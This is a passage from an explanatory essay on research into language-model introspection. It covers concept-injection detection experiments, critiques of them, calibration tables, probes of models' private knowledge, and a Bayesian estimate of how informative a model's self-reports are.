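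In Qwen, the signal was strong a few layers before the end and then faded, so the model often answered "no" even though it had information about the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* proposes a mechanism that could produce such answers. In it, the injection activates features called "evidence carriers", which suppress "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar circuit, in which familiar names suppress a default response of declining to answer.

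Training can make detection much more reliable. In 2026, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a Qwen model to detect injections. It detected up to 95.5% of them with no false alarms, and identified 71.2% of concepts it hadn't seen in training. This shows that a network can learn to report such changes, but not that models without this training have the same ability.

### Detecting an injection or just something odd

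Singh and colleagues question what these models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection had anything unusual about them, so a model could succeed by answering "yes" whenever something seemed odd. To distinguish detecting an injection from noticing anything odd, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

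The researchers couldn't test Claude this way because the experiment requires access to the network's internals. Lindsey's basic result held in both Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) and Qwen3 (32 billion), but these models also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers added a third option for changes to the prompt, neither model could reliably tell such changes from injections. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect that something has happened but can't reliably identify the injected concept, and often guess a common word.

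Singh and colleagues make a stronger case against another type of experiment. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to Llama's internal activations, gave Llama some labeled examples, and had it label new sentences. Because the labels came from Llama's activations, its success seemed to show that it could observe them.

But a simple classifier did at least as well using only the initial vectors for the words, before any layer of the network had processed them, so Llama could have got the labels right just by reading the sentences. When Singh and colleagues instead used labels based on a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama did little better than always choosing the more common label.

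They found the same problem in a 2026 test of whether models can report how strongly they favour a remembered fact over a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3 (70 billion weights) chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that would be harder to solve with only a general sense that something is odd. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them, and asked which word it was, allowing "none" as an answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights identified the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for a random choice among the ten. With random changes of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the models weren't just detecting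 a large disturbance.

These rates are probably higher than usual, because Zou and colleagues chose the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best. The models also gave false alarms. When no concept was injected, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time on average.

The researchers then traced how the information reached the answer. In each model, one or two attention heads helped select the word the model reported. When the researchers injected a concept at one word but made these heads attend to another, the model most often named the other word. This explains how an internal change can cause a report without the model reading its own output.

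Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the anomaly through an internal route and isn't just a direct translation of it. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the state as its own. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, and could be very reliable without involving a model of itself.

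Much of this disagreement is about what "introspection" should mean. Someone deciding whether to believe a report mainly needs to know whether it depends on the state it describes, and Zou and colleagues show that it can. But the trials in which only the prompt changed suggest that a model may respond to a real change in its activations and still give the wrong cause.

Models don't seem to be much better at controlling their activations than at reporting them. Lindsey found that a model's internal representation of aquariums was stronger when it was told to think about them while copying an unrelated sentence. But the instruction contained the word "aquariums", so the model could have got the concept from the prompt.

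Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed that clue. They had four open models repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score. The researchers calculated the score from the models' activations but didn't tell the models how. Any effects were small and inconsistent. In one test, the activations moved in the same direction even when the scores were random.

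### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is one kind of self-report that people can check by counting. A model is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and state the same levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right answers, model A | Right answers, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 8 |
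| 70% | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 32 |
| **Average 76%** | **100** | **76** | **55** |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B is overconfident by 21 percentage points on average, and only 64% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Its confidence is still useful, because its more confident answers are right more often. A third model that stated 55% confidence every time and got 55% of its answers right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell which answers to trust.

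Models that have only been pretrained tend to have calibrated next-token probabilities, because the training loss is lowest when those probabilities match the texts. But such a model may still be unable to predict whether it knows an answer before giving it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied this ability and found that models could estimate fairly accurately whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. It also compared models' predictions about themselves with other models' predictions about them. Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive for models about as capable as GPT-3.

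Some more recent models were still badly overconfident when asked which answer a seventeen-year-old wrote. But that task is unusual, so we can't infer from it how well current models are calibrated on ordinary factual questions.

Good calibration wouldn't prove privileged access either, because an observer could estimate a model's chance of success from the question alone. Almost any model is more likely to get the capital of France right than the birth date of an obscure musician. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activations contain anything more. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, some using that model's own activations on the question and others using a different model's.

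For three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the probes that used another model's activations generally did about as well. One reason was that the models tended to succeed on the same questions. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. Knowing which questions Gemma would get right was therefore enough to predict Llama's success about 80% of the time, without any information from inside Llama.

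Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The probes that used a model's own activations now had a consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on mathematical ones. The factual advantage grew gradually from the early to middle layers onward. This makes sense if the advantage comes from retrieving facts, since two models can store different facts but may make errors on the same calculations.

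The size of that advantage may exaggerate how much private information a model has, because the test puts outside probes at a disadvantage. If Gemma's activations contain a signal that Gemma will succeed, that signal is misleading about Llama on every question where the two disagree. Still, we wouldn't expect a consistent advantage if neither model had any private information.

Ashuach and colleagues show that a probe can extract this information before a model answers, but not that the model uses it when stating its confidence.

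### Do self-reports carry information?

These experiments support step 5 of the argument, that a model produces statements about itself in the same way as any other text. The attention heads that helped a model locate an injected concept had the same kind of function as those that carry information about Beats Music to the end of a sentence.

But the experiments also show that the activations a report describes can affect what the model writes, so step 6 doesn't follow from step 5 alone. The strength of a report as evidence depends on how much more often the model writes it when it is true than when it is false.

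With the explanatory document in the prompt, Qwen's probability of answering "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. If half of all conversations contained an injection, a "yes" would be right 98% of the time. A "no" would be much less informative, because 38% of those conversations would still contain an injection. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained an injection, the chance that a "yes" was right would be

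$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.399}{0.001 \times 0.399 + 0.999 \times 0.008} \approx 0.05$$

So a "yes" could be strong evidence in an experiment but weak evidence in ordinary use. Unusual prompts could weaken it further by producing more false alarms.

A user who asks a chatbot why it did something usually has no such error rates to go on. It is therefore reasonable to distrust the chatbot's explanation, because nobody has checked how closely it depends on the facts. The way the model produces text doesn't settle that question.
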